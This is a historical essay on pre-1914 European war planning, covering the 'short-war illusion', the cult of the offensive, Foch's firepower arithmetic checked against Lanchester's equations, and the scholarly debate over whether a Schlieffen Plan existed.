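# Short-war illusions and the cult of the offensive before 1914

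## Europe's armies and war plans before 1914, and what happened that autumn

Historians use the term "short-war illusion" for the mistaken expectation before 1914 that a war between Europe's great powers would end within weeks or months. They use "cult of the offensive" for the belief, strong among European armies in the same years, that attacking was superior to defending in almost all conditions. The First World War lasted from 28 July 1914 to 11 November 1918, and for most of that time attacking armies on the western front lost large numbers of men for small gains of ground.

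The phrases "short-war illusion" and "cult of the offensive" became standard in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025), an encyclopedia article on how Europeans pictured the coming conflict. Lancelot Farrar, a historian who worked on Germany, popularized the idea of a general short-war illusion. Scholars of those decades used both ideas to explain why governments chose war, arguing that military doctrine made a quick victory seem possible and the risk acceptable. Morgan-Owen thinks recent research has overturned much of that account. To follow the debate, readers need to know about the alliances, how the armies worked, and what lessons they had drawn from earlier wars.

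### The two alliances

Germany and Austria-Hungary signed a secret defensive treaty, the Dual Alliance, on 7 October 1879, mainly against a Russian attack. Italy joined them in the Triple Alliance of 20 May 1882. By 1914 neither Germany nor Austria-Hungary trusted Italy much, with reason, since it stayed neutral that summer and entered the war on the other side in May 1915. Germany and Austria-Hungary fought as the Central Powers, and the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria later joined them.

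France and Russia formed the opposing alliance. Their general staffs signed a military convention in August 1892, which gained the status of a treaty on 4 January 1894. It contained much more military detail than the German treaties (Kronenbitter 2019, *Alliance System 1914*). If any member of the Triple Alliance mobilized, France and Russia had to mobilize all their forces at once, without further consultation. The convention required France to field 1.3 million men against Germany and Russia 700,000 or 800,000, quickly enough that Germany would have to fight in the east and the west at the same time.

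Britain had looser ties. It settled colonial disputes with France on 8 April 1904 and with Russia on 31 August 1907, and neither agreement obliged it to fight. British and French officers secretly planned for 100,000 to 120,000 British troops to deploy beside the French army, but the British cabinet learned of these plans only in 1912. France, Russia and Britain together were known as the Entente. Kronenbitter argues that leaders doubted whether their allies would stand by them, and that this made them readier to take risks in a crisis. An older view instead blames the war on the rigidity of the alliance blocs.

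### Conscripts, reservists and trains

The continental powers raised their armies by compulsory service. Young men served two or three years, then went home and remained liable for recall as reservists. A state could therefore keep a moderate army in peacetime and expand it into a very large one within weeks. The military historian Michael Howard gives figures in his 1990 essay *Europe 1914*, republished by HistoryNet. Germany had 800,000 soldiers in peacetime and 3.8 million in war. France, with only 60 percent of Germany's population, had to keep its conscripts for three years to reach 700,000 and 3.5 million. Britain had a small volunteer army.

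Mobilization turned the peacetime army into the wartime one and moved it to the frontier. Reservists reported to a depot, drew their uniforms and rifles, and joined their units. Each unit then took a train to an assembly area near the border, from which the armies could march. According to Britain's National Archives, every unit had to be ready at a given hour on a given day for a particular train, which ran to a fixed timetable.

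Railways had made it possible to mobilise on a new scale. European track tripled between 1870 and 1914, to 180,000 miles. According to the historian Martin van Creveld's figures, quoted in The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a double line could carry twelve trains a day at best in 1870 and sixty on the eve of the First World War. Soldiers concluded that whichever army assembled first could strike while the enemy was still unloading, and might even win before the enemy was ready.

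Russia needed a month or more to assemble its army, at least twice as long as Germany and Austria-Hungary, because it had few railway lines running west from its interior (*1914-1918-Online*). Once under way, though, Russia could bring more men forward. Austrian railway experts calculated that Russia could run 260 trains a day to the deployment zones against their own 153, and that their troops would be at a growing disadvantage from the fifteenth day of mobilization (Rauchensteiner, *The First World War*). The two findings are probably compatible, since Russia's network was densest in its western provinces. Both gave planners in Berlin and Vienna reason to act in the first weeks, before the Russian army was complete, and the German plan to beat France before turning on Russia depended on that interval.

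### What a general staff did

A general staff was the body of professional officers that prepared an army's war plans. Prussia, the largest German state, created the first one, choosing its members by merit and training them rigorously. The German General Staff planned deployments and operations, collected information about foreign armies and studied past wars, and in wartime it was to direct the troops. In peacetime it had less power than its reputation suggests. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, calls its position the weakest in the military hierarchy, because the War Ministry, under the chancellor, decided the army's size and equipment. The staff wanted more men, and the ministry resisted. In the 1890s Germany's population was 50 percent larger than France's, but its standing army was smaller.

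Civilian leaders approved the staff's operational plans, but Stein finds that they deferred to the soldiers on the content. Under this division of labor, the officers who planned how Germany would fight could not decide how much ammunition it would have.

### The wars of 1866 and 1870

Prussia's reputation rested on two wars. In 1866 it fought Austria for the leadership of Germany. According to *War and Peace in Europe from Napoleon to the Kaiser* (Evans, 2010), recent reforms had given Prussia a large reserve, and its planners had built the campaign around a close study of the railways. The Austrians had few lines and moved mainly on foot and on horseback. Helmuth von Moltke the elder, chief of the Prussian General Staff, whose nephew held the corresponding post in 1914, sent three armies to converge on the enemy in Bohemia. On 3 July they fought the battle of Königgrätz, also called Sadowa.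 Only two of the armies had arrived when it began. The third, 100,000 strong, came up in the afternoon and charged into the Austrian right flank. Prussia lost about 9,000 men, while the Austrians and their Saxon allies lost more than 40,000. Three weeks later an armistice ended the war.

In July 1870 France declared war on Prussia. Within three weeks, a million men reported for duty in Prussia and northern Germany, and trains carried nearly half a million of them to the French frontier. The French had only 250,000 men at the front by the first battles. At Sedan on 1 and 2 September, the Germans captured Emperor Napoleon III and more than 100,000 of his soldiers.

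Evans remarks that Sedan should have ended the conflict, as Sadowa had ended the Austrian one. The Germans won at Sedan less than seven weeks into the war, but the war lasted nearly five months more. A republican government took over in Paris and mobilized another 500,000 troops, and the Germans had to spread out across a hostile country. They besieged Paris from 19 September, and the starving city held out until the armistice of 28 January 1871.

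Most European armies took their lesson from the seven weeks. Rachel Chrastil, a historian of the war, writes in a passage quoted by New Statesman (2023) that they should raise "a well-trained nation-at-arms" and be able to mobilize it swiftly on the enemy's border. Other states expanded conscription and improved their general staffs. The German armies of 1870 had been ready to fight within eighteen days, and Aspects of History's *The Franco-Prussian War & the Road to the Great War* traces the German strategy of 1914 back to that speed. Newland (2005), in *Victories Are Not Enough*, a study for the US Army War College, argues that German planners relied on a quick victory from the mid-1860s onward because of their experience from 1864 to 1871 and because they knew Germany probably could not sustain a long war of attrition.

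Russia and Japan had fought a more recent war with modern weapons, which lasted well over a year in 1904 and 1905. Howard argues that its length made little impression on soldiers because both armies had fought at the end of long and difficult supply lines. In Europe the lines were short and the armies stood ready, so the German wars looked like the better guide. The choice was selective but not absurd, since the war of 1870 had lasted only about six months, even with the siege of Paris. Howard thinks governments took that as roughly the longest a new war could last.

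### Three meanings of "attack"

Arguments about the cult of the offensive often go wrong because the word "attack" can mean three things. In a tactical attack, troops cross ground under fire to take a position, usually over a few hundred or a few thousand meters and within hours. An operational attack is a campaign in which whole armies move for days or weeks to defeat the enemy in a region, for instance by marching around his flank. In a strategic offensive, a state chooses to invade first instead of waiting for the enemy to invade.

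At Königgrätz, Prussia was on the offensive strategically and operationally, but the infantry in its center fought on the defensive tactically. Prussia had taken the war into Austrian territory, and its armies were converging on the enemy. When the Austrians advanced against the Prussian center, the infantry there shot them down with breech-loading rifles, which a man could reload lying under cover. The battle is evidence both that a bold campaign can win a war in weeks and that frontal attacks against good rifles fail.

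The soldiers of 1914 had different reasons for strategic offensives and for tactical attacks, and a reason for one was not necessarily a reason for the other. The best case for invading first was that it could disrupt the enemy's mobilization and force him to fight at a disadvantage, but this did not help a battalion cross an open field. The killing power of machine guns and quick-firing artillery was a direct argument against tactical attacks, but it was an argument against a strategic offensive only if the invader had to keep making such attacks to win. An invader could also seize territory early, dig in, and leave such attacks to the other side, which is roughly what Germany did in France and Belgium for much of the war.

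### Expecting, hoping and planning

The phrase "short war" causes a similar confusion because it can refer to an expectation, a hope or a plan. People may hope for a short war without thinking one likely. An army may also plan for one, arranging its campaign and supplies for a few months of fighting, whatever its commanders believe about the odds. Fear can produce such a plan as easily as confidence can, because a staff that thinks it would lose a long war has good reason to stake everything on a quick one.

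According to Stein, Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff until the winter of 1905–06, was convinced that his army could defeat France within a few weeks. His successor, the younger Moltke, came to believe that the war would be long but kept the plan for a fast offensive in the west. He also pressed for long-term stockpiles, but the War Ministry blocked him. Morgan-Owen describes British observers who hoped the Russian "steam-roller" would strike the decisive blow while their own side held on in the west.

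An army that believed in a short war would have thin stocks of shells and an offensive war plan, but so would an army that dreaded a long war and gambled on avoiding it. Historians can distinguish the two only with other evidence, such as private letters, confidential memoranda and precautions taken alongside the main plans. Popular sayings are not much help either. Morgan-Owen notes that the promise of a war "over by Christmas" emerged in the recruiting climate of 1914, as a reproach to men who had not yet enlisted. Howard held that both statesmen and soldiers assumed a short war. Morgan-Owen finds no such consensus on any side, and reads the emphasis on vigorous attack as an attempt to escape the long war that commanders feared.

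### From Sarajevo to the trenches

The war grew out of a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which drew in the allies of both within five weeks.

- 28 June 1914: a Bosnian Serb assassin kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo.
- Early July: Germany promises to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, the so-called blank cheque.
- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia.
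- 30 July: Russia orders general mobilization.
- 1 August: Germany declares war on Russia. France and Germany both order general mobilization.
- 3 August: Germany, having demanded free passage through neutral Belgium, declares war on France.
- 4 August: German troops enter Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany.
- August: French offensives along the German and Belgian borders fail with terrible losses. Russia invades East Prussia and loses most of an army at Tannenberg at the end of the month.
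- 5–12 September: the French and British stop the German advance at the river Marne, east of Paris, and push it back. The Germans dig in along the river Aisne.
- Mid-September to November: each side tries to get round the other's northern flank until the front reaches the coast. Heavy fighting at Ypres, in Flanders, ends without a breakthrough.
- December: a continuous line of trenches runs from the Channel coast to the Swiss border.

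Stig Förster writes in *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999) that the great opening offensives of the continental armies had all failed disastrously by the middle of September 1914. Howard adds that the armies did fight the war of movement they had prepared for. It lasted some months in the west and much longer in the east, where the front never froze in the same way. He also notes that the worst losses of 1914, those of the French in Alsace in August and of the British and Germans in Flanders in November, came when moving armies ran into each other, not in assaults on prepared trenches. In the west the line of December moved little for more than three years, and the fighting ended on 11 November 1918, when an exhausted Germany, its allies beaten and its armies in retreat, signed an armistice.

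## Whether modern firepower favored the attacker

The weapons that stopped the armies of 1914 had been developed over the previous decades. According to 1914-1918-online's *Military Developments of World War I*, two waves of technology changed the battlefield between 1830 and 1910. Breech-loading rifles, which fired faster and more accurately than older guns, came first, followed by smokeless powder and repeating rifles. A musketeer of Napoleon's time fired two or three rounds a minute and seldom hit a man more than 100 meters away. A trained soldier of 1914 could fire ten to fifteen aimed rounds a minute from a magazine rifle, which held several cartridges. His bullets could endanger a group of men 1,000 meters away, and because his powder made no cloud of smoke, they could rarely see where he was.

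A machine gun fired 400 to 600 rounds a minute. The French 75-millimeter field gun had a barrel that slid back and returned after each shot, so the crew did not have to aim again. It could fire about fifteen shells a minute at targets more than six kilometers away. Its shrapnel shells burst in the air and scattered nearly 300 lead balls over the ground.

An attacker's danger depended mainly on how long he spent under fire. Infantry walking briskly cover about 100 meters a minute. Men attacking a line of muskets were in serious danger for about a minute, and each defender had time for two or three shots. Men who came under effective rifle fire at 600 meters needed six minutes to reach the defenders, each of whom could fire sixty rounds in that time. Attackers had to stop running to lie down and shoot back. Barbed wire held them up where the fire was heaviest. A defender in a trench showed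 only his head and shoulders, and shrapnel did him little harm.

Machine guns alone did not make attacks impossible, though many people think they did. ACOUP's *No Man's Land, Part II* (2021), a historian's account of the later trench fighting, explains that attackers with a heavy artillery barrage could take the enemy's forward positions, often without losing more men than the defenders did. In August 1914, however, most armies had few heavy guns in the field, and their infantry usually attacked without such support.

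### Foch's arithmetic

Many officers denied that better weapons favored the defender. Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the French staff college and commanded the Allied armies in 1918, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Principles of War*, a book that grew out of his lectures. He reasoned that good tactics had always meant gathering more rifles and guns than the enemy at a chosen spot. If rifles improved, the attacker would have both more and better rifles there, so his advantage would grow.

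Foch offered a calculation as proof that better firearms favored the attacker. Two battalions, or 2,000 men, attack one battalion of 1,000. With rifles that fire one shot a minute, the attackers fire 2,000 bullets a minute and the defenders 1,000, a surplus of 1,000 for the attackers. With rifles that fire ten shots a minute, the totals are 20,000 and 10,000, and the surplus is 10,000. Foch concluded that as firearms improved, the attacker's superiority in fire grew quickly and his moral superiority even faster.

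Foch (1911), in the French edition of *Des principes de la guerre*, described the battlefield as starting 5,000 to 6,000 meters from the enemy's position and accepted that attacking infantry suffered badly from modern fire as they advanced. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, cites Foch's calculation as an example of the period's mythical reasoning but does not work out where it fails.

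### Lanchester's equations

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a way to test it in October 1914, while the armies in France were digging in. Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, describes a fight in which every man can aim at any man on the other side. In the notation of attackers and defenders, his two equations are:

dA/dt = −dD

dD/dt = −aA

A and D are the numbers of attackers and defenders still fighting, and t is time in minutes. The left-hand sides are the rates at which those numbers change, and the minus signs mean the numbers are falling. On the right, d is the number of attackers one defender puts out of action each minute, and a is the number of defenders one attacker puts out of action each minute. The term dD means d times D, so attackers are lost faster when there are more defenders or the defenders shoot better.

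Multiplying the upper equation by aA and the lower one by dD makes their right-hand sides identical, so aA² − dD² stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive, the attackers win, and setting D to zero gives the number of survivors. Under what Lanchester called the n-square law, a force's strength equals the effectiveness of one man multiplied by the square of the number of men.

In Foch's example the men on both sides are equally effective, so a equals d. The attackers wipe out the defenders and have √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732, men left, a loss of about 268. If every rifle fires ten times as fast, a and d both rise tenfold and cancel out, so the attackers still finish with about 1,732 men, in a tenth of the time. Foch was right that a two-to-one advantage wins such a fight, but wrong that faster rifles increase the advantage, because the fire that hits the attackers grows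 along with their surplus of bullets.

The result changes if the defenders lie in a trench while the attackers cross open ground, making each defender several times as effective as each attacker. The table shows what happens when 2,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders. Its last column uses Lanchester's alternative equations for men who fire into an area rather than at individuals.

| Effectiveness of one defender compared with one attacker | Result with aimed fire | Result with area fire |
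|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,732 attackers left | 1,000 attackers left |
| Twice as effective | 1,414 attackers left | Both sides destroyed |
| Four times | Both sides destroyed | 500 defenders left |
| Nine times | 745 defenders left | 778 defenders left |

With aimed fire, a fourfold advantage in effectiveness per man for the defenders cancels the attackers' two-to-one superiority in numbers. If the advantage is ninefold, the attackers need three men to one to match the defenders. Foch left out that faster rifles can widen this gap. A man in a trench can fire all ten shots a minute that his rifle allows, but a man running toward him can fire hardly any, so a faster rifle raises the defender's effectiveness much more than the attacker's.

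The model has serious limits, and Lanchester named several of them. He could not put morale, training or leadership into the equations, though he pointed out that simply comparing the sizes of two armies leaves them out too. The square law also depends on aimed fire. When men shoot at a ridge or a stretch of trench, the advantage of numbers shrinks, as the last column of the table shows. In a real assault, defenders could aim at individual attackers, who often fired back at a parapet, so the attackers fared worse than under either equation alone. The model also leaves out artillery, reserves and soldiers fleeing.

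Lanchester's square law also does not fit the evidence well in the air, where he expected it to apply. Horwood, MacKay and Price compared the law with data from several air campaigns and found that the fighting did not follow it, and that attack and defense behaved differently. The equations can show that Foch's conclusion does not follow from his own figures, but they cannot predict how many men would have reached a German trench.

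### Morale and initiative

Foch's case for the attack rested on courage as well as firepower. He thought peacetime training misled officers because it could measure rifle fire against a target but not courage. His example was the Alma, a Crimean War battle in which French troops stormed steep heights held by a Russian army. On maneuvers, he wrote, the same battle would count as a Russian victory because of the ground.

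Foch also used the war of 1870. French commanders trusted in their infantry's rifle, which was better than the Prussians', so they took up strong positions and waited. Foch quoted the German general Colmar von der Goltz, who thought this defensive doctrine had ruined the French army's spirit. The side with the better rifle did stand on the defensive and lose, but the Germans also had far more men at the frontier and better artillery, so the war is not proof that spirit decided the outcome.

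The belief that morale mattered was plausible, because defenders are frightened too, and some will shoot wildly or leave if they believe the attackers will reach them. The French colonel Charles Ardant du Picq, who died in the war of 1870, made the soldier's fear and confidence the center of his work on battle. In a 1920 letter printed at the front of the American translation (Ardant du Picq, 1921), Foch still called moral force the most powerful element in an army's strength.

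Some officers went further and held that attacking created the superior morale it required. Van Evera quotes the French captain Georges Gilbert, who wrote that the offensive "doubles the energy of the troops", and the British general R.C.B. Haking, who thought it would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". In France, Colonel de Grandmaison took the idea to its extreme. In Lanchester's terms, attackers would have to frighten the defenders enough to reduce d, the effectiveness of each defender. If cover made each defender nine times as effective as each attacker, 2,000 attackers would have to reduce the effectiveness of 1,000 defenders by more than half to reach even odds, while their own losses were frightening them too.

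A better argument for the attack was that it gave the initiative. Foch observed that a few men could now hold a front, so a commander could defend most of his line thinly and gather a mass of troops to attack in one place. The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi accepted that defense was the stronger form of fighting but thought the offensive far superior in war as a whole. He argued, among other things, that larger armies took longer to move, so a defender would be slow to respond.

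Railways were the weak point in these arguments for an operational attack. A defender could bring up reserves by train behind his own lines, while attackers who had broken in were still walking. How much this helped depended on how much ground each army had to cover. John Kuehn, a historian at the US Army's staff college, argues in War on the Rocks' *The Great War* that the defender's advantage from 1914 to 1917 was greatest in cramped theaters such as the western front.

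### Plevna, South Africa and Manchuria

Soldiers before 1914 could check these arguments against three fairly recent wars. In 1877 a Russian army invading the Ottoman Empire attacked Plevna, in present-day Bulgaria, where Turkish troops had dug earthworks and had modern breech-loading rifles and plenty of ammunition. The Russians, later joined by their Romanian allies, assaulted the town twice in July and again in September, and lost more than 25,000 men. They then surrounded it and starved the garrison into surrender in December, and Russia went on to win the war.

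In South Africa the Boers fought the British with German magazine rifles, modern artillery and barbed wire. At Colenso on 15 December 1899, British troops attacked entrenched riflemen they could barely see. The British lost about 1,100 men and the Boers about 40. The following year much larger British forces marched round the Boer positions and took the capitals of both republics, although a guerrilla war lasted until 1902.

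Russia and Japan fought with trenches, wire, quick-firing guns and machine guns in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905. Every great power sent observers, and staff officers studied their reports closely, according to HistoryNet. At Port Arthur, a Russian fortress and naval base, the Japanese launched four frontal offensives. None of them fully broke through the defense, according to an article published by the Austrian army, the Bundesheer. The last took a hill that allowed the Japanese to destroy the Russian ships in the harbor. The fortress surrendered in January 1905, after the Japanese had lost nearly 60,000 men killed and wounded. At Mukden, the last great land battle, they lost about 75,000 men. The Russians lost nearly 90,000, including prisoners, and retreated.

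Frontal assaults were extremely costly in all three wars, but the army that kept attacking won each of them. An officer could reasonably conclude from Plevna and Colenso that he should go round the enemy or bring more guns instead of attacking head-on. Manchuria seemed more encouraging, because the Russians had most of the weapons that were supposed to make a position impregnable and still gave up one position after another to infantry that accepted heavy losses. Roads to the Great War (2020) quotes the British brigadier Launcelot Kiggell, who said that the War Office had wrongly decided after South Africa that firepower was decisive. He thought Manchuria had proved otherwise: "Victory is now won actually by the bayonet, or by the fear of it."

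Kuehn calls this lesson misleading but not unreasonable, partly because the Japanese played down how close the land war had come to stalemate. The bayonet was only one of several causes of Japan's success. Japanese troops also used heavy howitzers and siege tunnels at Port Arthur, and at Mukden they threatened to get round the Russian flanks. Observers who credited the bayonet were also judging from a war that Japan had ended, with American mediation, before its army ran out of men.

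### What the officers understood

*Men against Fire* (Howard 1984), the best-known essay on this reasoning, opens with Jan Bloch, the Warsaw financier who forecast in 1898 that firepower would bring armies to a standstill. Kuehn draws on Howard when he argues that European armies took their doctrine from these three wars, expecting the enemy to kill many of their men but hoping that spirit would carry enough of the others across the field of fire. Van Evera, in the same issue of *International Security* as Howard, held that Europeans had largely overlooked the lessons of these wars. The observers' reports count against him if he means that officers did not notice the firepower, but he has a better case if he means that they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

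Antulio Echevarria, a historian of German military thought, argues in *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002) that there was a compelling military reason to stress the offensive spirit, especially after Manchuria. He says the theorists wanted soldiers strong enough to make use of the new weapons and did not think courage could replace them. A StrategyPage review of his book *After Clausewitz* describes how German writers worried about keeping control of troops who had to spread out to survive. Jonathan Bailey, a British general and historian, is more critical. He writes that armies studying Manchuria made a mantra of the saying that the moral is to the physical as three to one, and as a result neglected the most obvious lessons about organizing and using their weapons.

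Both can be right, because a battalion may be unable to carry out a sound theory. Spreading out under fire and advancing in short rushes, while others shoot to keep the enemy's heads down, takes practice and trust in small groups of men. The troops Charles de Gaulle fought with as a lieutenant in August 1914 used simpler tactics. *Unjustly Accused*, an article defending Foch, quotes his memory of officers standing upright until they died and a few platoons charging with the bayonet. He concluded that "not all the courage in the world could withstand this fire". Kuehn argues that Foch and officers like him had understood the need for morale better than the need for training, which was hard to give a mass army of conscripts. In his judgment, the French army did not have the soldiers and methods it needed until 1918, after three years of fighting.

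## The Schlieffen Plan: quick victory over France before turning on Russia

Germany's generals had a strategic reason to attack, apart from any theory about rifles and courage. Once France and Russia were allies, the General Staff expected to fight both at once with fewer men than they had combined. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) includes the answer Alfred von Schlieffen gave his officers after an exercise in 1901. He reasoned that because Germany lay between its enemies, it could move troops from one frontier to the other by rail. If it split its army, each enemy would outnumber the half it faced. It should therefore attack one enemy with almost its whole army, hold off the other with a small force, and then move the army back across Germany for the second campaign.

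The staff chose to attack France first. The younger Moltke explained in December 1911 that France had no great reserves of men and could hardly continue a long war after losing the first big battles, while the Russians could retreat into their vast interior and drag the war out.

The plan depended on beating France and bringing the army back east before Russia grew dangerous. Planners counted from the first day of mobilization. According to Stein's article for 1914-1918-online, they hoped to destroy the French army in about forty days, not much longer than the month or more Russia needed to mobilize. After mobilizing, the Russians would still have to march. General Bruno von Mudra told Moltke in 1911 that Germany must beat France before strong Russian forces crossed the Oder, a deadline that left room to give up some eastern territory for a time.

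The staff's own exercises produced less favorable figures. In 1905 Schlieffen held a staff ride, in which officers played through a campaign on maps. Gerhard Gross has reconstructed it from copies of lost records. Terence Zuber's *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011* describes a war game from the end of the same year and a map the staff drew in 1911.

| Day of mobilization | Event | Source of the figure |
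|---|---|---|
| 27 | Russian armies attack East Prussia | War game, late 1905 |
| 31 | German right wing reaches the Somme, in northern France | Map, 1911 |
| 34 | German troops cross the Seine near Rouen, west of Paris | Staff ride, 1905, one version |
| 56 | German troops have pushed the French army toward the Swiss border | Staff ride, 1905, another version |

The last row matters most because it dates the defeat of the French army, not just the arrival of German troops in France. Schlieffen commanded the German side in that exercise and still needed sixteen days more than the usual forty. From about 1910, German intelligence reported that Russia could mobilize faster, which would leave Germany less time to defeat France. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest the Russian army would be too strong for Germany to have much hope of winning.

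### The memorandum of 1905–06

Schlieffen set out his campaign in a memorandum for Moltke called "War against France", which he dated December 1905 and finished early the next year, as he retired. It covered a war against France, possibly with England on the French side, and left Russia out. Russia had just lost to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, and the historian Robert Foley shows in his chapter for Ehlert and colleagues that Schlieffen expected its army to keep getting worse. The memorandum has no day-by-day timetable and no race against the Russians. Moltke had to use a campaign designed for one front in a two-front war.

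Schlieffen (1905), translated as *The Schlieffen Plan*, proposed attacking France through Luxembourg, Belgium and the southern Netherlands. France had fortified its border with Germany from Belfort, near Switzerland, to Verdun, and he judged that besieging the fortresses would take a huge army and a great deal of time. An attack on Nancy could at best drive the French back to the forts just behind the city, and a march round the southern end meant beating Switzerland first. The French border with Belgium was only partly fortified, and hardly any troops stood there. He thought that Germany could make a treaty with the Dutch, and that the Belgian army would withdraw into the fortress of Antwerp.

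The German line was to wheel left, pivoting near Metz. An army corps had two divisions, or roughly 40,000 men, and a reserve corps was a similar body of recalled reservists. Schlieffen put 23 army corps and 12½ reserve corps into the wheel and left 3½ army corps and 1½ reserve corps in Lorraine, a ratio of about seven to one. The Lorraine force was to attack Nancy to tie down as many French troops as possible. If the French did not counterattack there, two of its corps were to go by rail to the far end of the right wing.

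Eight army corps would cross the Meuse north of Liège on five roads, and a ninth would cross south of the city. They had to get through the narrow space between Brussels and Namur before they met the French in strength. Seven reserve corps would follow, and Schlieffen assigned five to surround Antwerp, though he thought even five might be too few.

The right wing would then attack the French from the northwest. Schlieffen hoped they would counterattack so that he could beat them in the open. If they instead stood behind the Aisne and Oise with their left flank at Paris, the Germans would have to go round the city. Seven army corps would march past it and six more would surround it on the west and south. Above all, the French must not escape southward, because that would mean an "endless war". The Germans had to keep turning the French left flank until they had pushed the French army east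 against the backs of its own fortresses and the Swiss frontier, where they would destroy it.

The six corps that Schlieffen assigned to surround Paris did not exist. He proposed to raise at least eight new corps after mobilization, largely from the battalions that trained replacements for the regiments at the front. Zuber counts 96 divisions in the scheme, but the German army had 72 in 1906. Schlieffen knew he was short of men, and wrote that the Germans would be "too weak" to continue past Paris whatever preparations they made, because an attacker grows weaker as he advances while the defender grows stronger.

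His staff had already objected to such imaginary troops. Gross describes a 1904 exercise in which Schlieffen gave the German side 36 reserve divisions. Some of his officers doubted that the army could form them, and he used 23 in the next exercise. The real deployment plan for that year had 20, five of them in the east.

### What the younger Moltke changed

Moltke kept the march through Belgium but spared the Netherlands, mainly so that Germany could trade through a neutral neighbor if Britain imposed a blockade. Annika Mombauer explains in the volume by Ehlert and colleagues that some 600,000 men of the two right-hand armies, with their horses and supplies, now had to enter Belgium through a gap only a few kilometers wide between Aachen and the Dutch border. Liège blocked the way. Schlieffen had intended to march around it on Dutch soil, but Moltke's staff planned to storm it in the first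 days of the war. Mombauer points out that German troops would therefore attack a neutral state before diplomats had time to settle the crisis.

Moltke also strengthened the left wing because he doubted that the French would wait behind their forts. His deployment for 1913–14 put 26 corps into the five armies of the right wing and eight into the two armies of the left, a ratio of a little over three to one, compared with seven to one in the memorandum. After the war Schlieffen's admirers said that Germany would have won without this change.

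The comparison is unfair to Moltke because Schlieffen's ratio was based on an army that Germany did not have. Zuber, citing Erich Ludendorff, who had worked on the plans, puts the right wing at 54 divisions in both Schlieffen's real deployment plan of 1905 and Moltke's plan of 1914. The memorandum gave it 82. According to 1914-1918-online, Moltke reinforced Alsace-Lorraine with eight newly formed divisions, so he did not take them from the right wing. He could have sent them to Belgium instead, but the roads there were already full.

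Moltke was less willing than Schlieffen to let the Russians occupy East Prussia, and he assigned one army, the Eighth, to defend it. In April 1913 the staff stopped updating its alternative plan, which would have sent most of the army against Russia. From then on Germany had a single war plan, under which even a war that grew out of a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Russia would begin with a German attack on France through Belgium.

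Moltke wrote that if the main French army came out into Lorraine, there would be no point in continuing the march through Belgium, and the Germans should attack it where it stood. But he insisted on attacking in the west. On 5 August 1914 he told the Bavarian envoy in Berlin that attacking straight across the Franco-German frontier would have taken three months and given Russia too long a start.

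### Whether there was a Schlieffen Plan

Zuber, a former US Army major, rejects much of this account. In a 1999 article and a 2002 book, he argued that German officers invented the Schlieffen Plan after the war so that they could blame Moltke, who had died in 1916, for failing to carry it out. He thinks Schlieffen wrote the memorandum to argue for a larger army, and takes the missing divisions as proof. Zuber also relies heavily on exercises, including a war game in late 1905 in which Schlieffen defended on both fronts, moved troops by rail and counterattacked close to the border. In a 1906 exercise, Moltke said that if the French attacked in Lorraine, the right wing should turn south to meet them. Zuber concludes that neither man planned to march around Paris, and that both expected the war in the west to begin with a French attack.

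Terence Holmes replied that Zuber had misunderstood the plan. As Zuber summarizes Holmes's argument, Schlieffen's principle was a strong right wing that would envelop the French wherever it found them, and he reluctantly added the march round Paris in case they had taken up positions on the Oise. Holmes agreed that the army was too weak, but read the memorandum as a plan that also showed how much the army had to grow. Zuber answered that the only important maps in the file show the route west of Paris, and that a war plan has to use troops that already exist.

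In the collection by Ehlert and colleagues, Foley objects to using exercises as evidence, arguing that Schlieffen used them mainly to train officers and often set them up to favour one side. The General Staff sent reports on its staff rides to all 25 army corps, which it would hardly have done if the reports had disclosed the war plan. Foley also cites a surviving summary of the deployment orders for 1905–06, which, for a war with France alone, placed the whole army north of Metz, ready to advance through Belgium and the Netherlands.

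Mombauer shows that in December 1912 Moltke told the chancellor that Germany would have to violate Belgian neutrality to attack France, without claiming that this would forestall a French move into Belgium. She also shows that officers were talking about Schlieffen's plan long before the war was lost. On 10 September 1914, as the army retreated from the Marne, the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, wrote in his diary: "Schlieffen's notes have come to an end, and so have the wits of Moltke."

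Gross found records that Zuber had not used. General Friedrich von Boetticher had copied many of Schlieffen's papers in the early 1930s, before bombs destroyed the army archive in 1945. The copies cover the 1905 staff ride, in which Schlieffen played the German side and beat his opponents deep inside France. Zuber, working from an article published in 1938, wrote that German troops never entered France in that exercise. The two accounts may be partly compatible. Gross says that Schlieffen played one round and then repeated it against improved French defenses, and Zuber seems to be describing the first. But the second round disproves Zuber's claim that Schlieffen never tried out the march.

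Gross accepts part of Zuber's case. He describes the memorandum as guidance for Moltke, not a finished plan of operations. He thinks Schlieffen was far less dogmatic than historians had supposed and regarded the march round Paris as the worst case. Ehlert and colleagues conclude that Zuber started a valuable debate but that calling the plan a myth goes too far, and 1914-1918-online reports that many historians opposed his interpretation. Zuber has maintained his position, publishing replies to Gross and Holmes in 2010 and another book in 2011.

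On this evidence, Zuber is right that Germany never had the army described in the memorandum and that Moltke went to war in 1914 with his own plan, but he is wrong that the plan was defensive. Moltke had said for years that Germany would attack France through Belgium, and it did so in August 1914.

### Liège and the march through Belgium

The right wing could not move until Germany held the roads and railways at Liège, which meant taking a city ringed by twelve forts. Six brigades attacked on the night of 5 August, the fourth day of mobilization, without waiting for their reservists. Most of the columns lost heavily and fell back. Ludendorff took over a column whose commander had died, led it between the forts, and captured the citadel on 7 August. The forts' guns still covered the roads, so the Germans brought up 42-centimeter howitzers, and the last forts surrendered on 16 August.

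The main advance began a day or two later. The Germans lost a few days at most, because their armies were still assembling for much of that time. The Belgians did more lasting harm by blowing up railway bridges and tunnels, and the Germans had only a small part of the network running again by early September.

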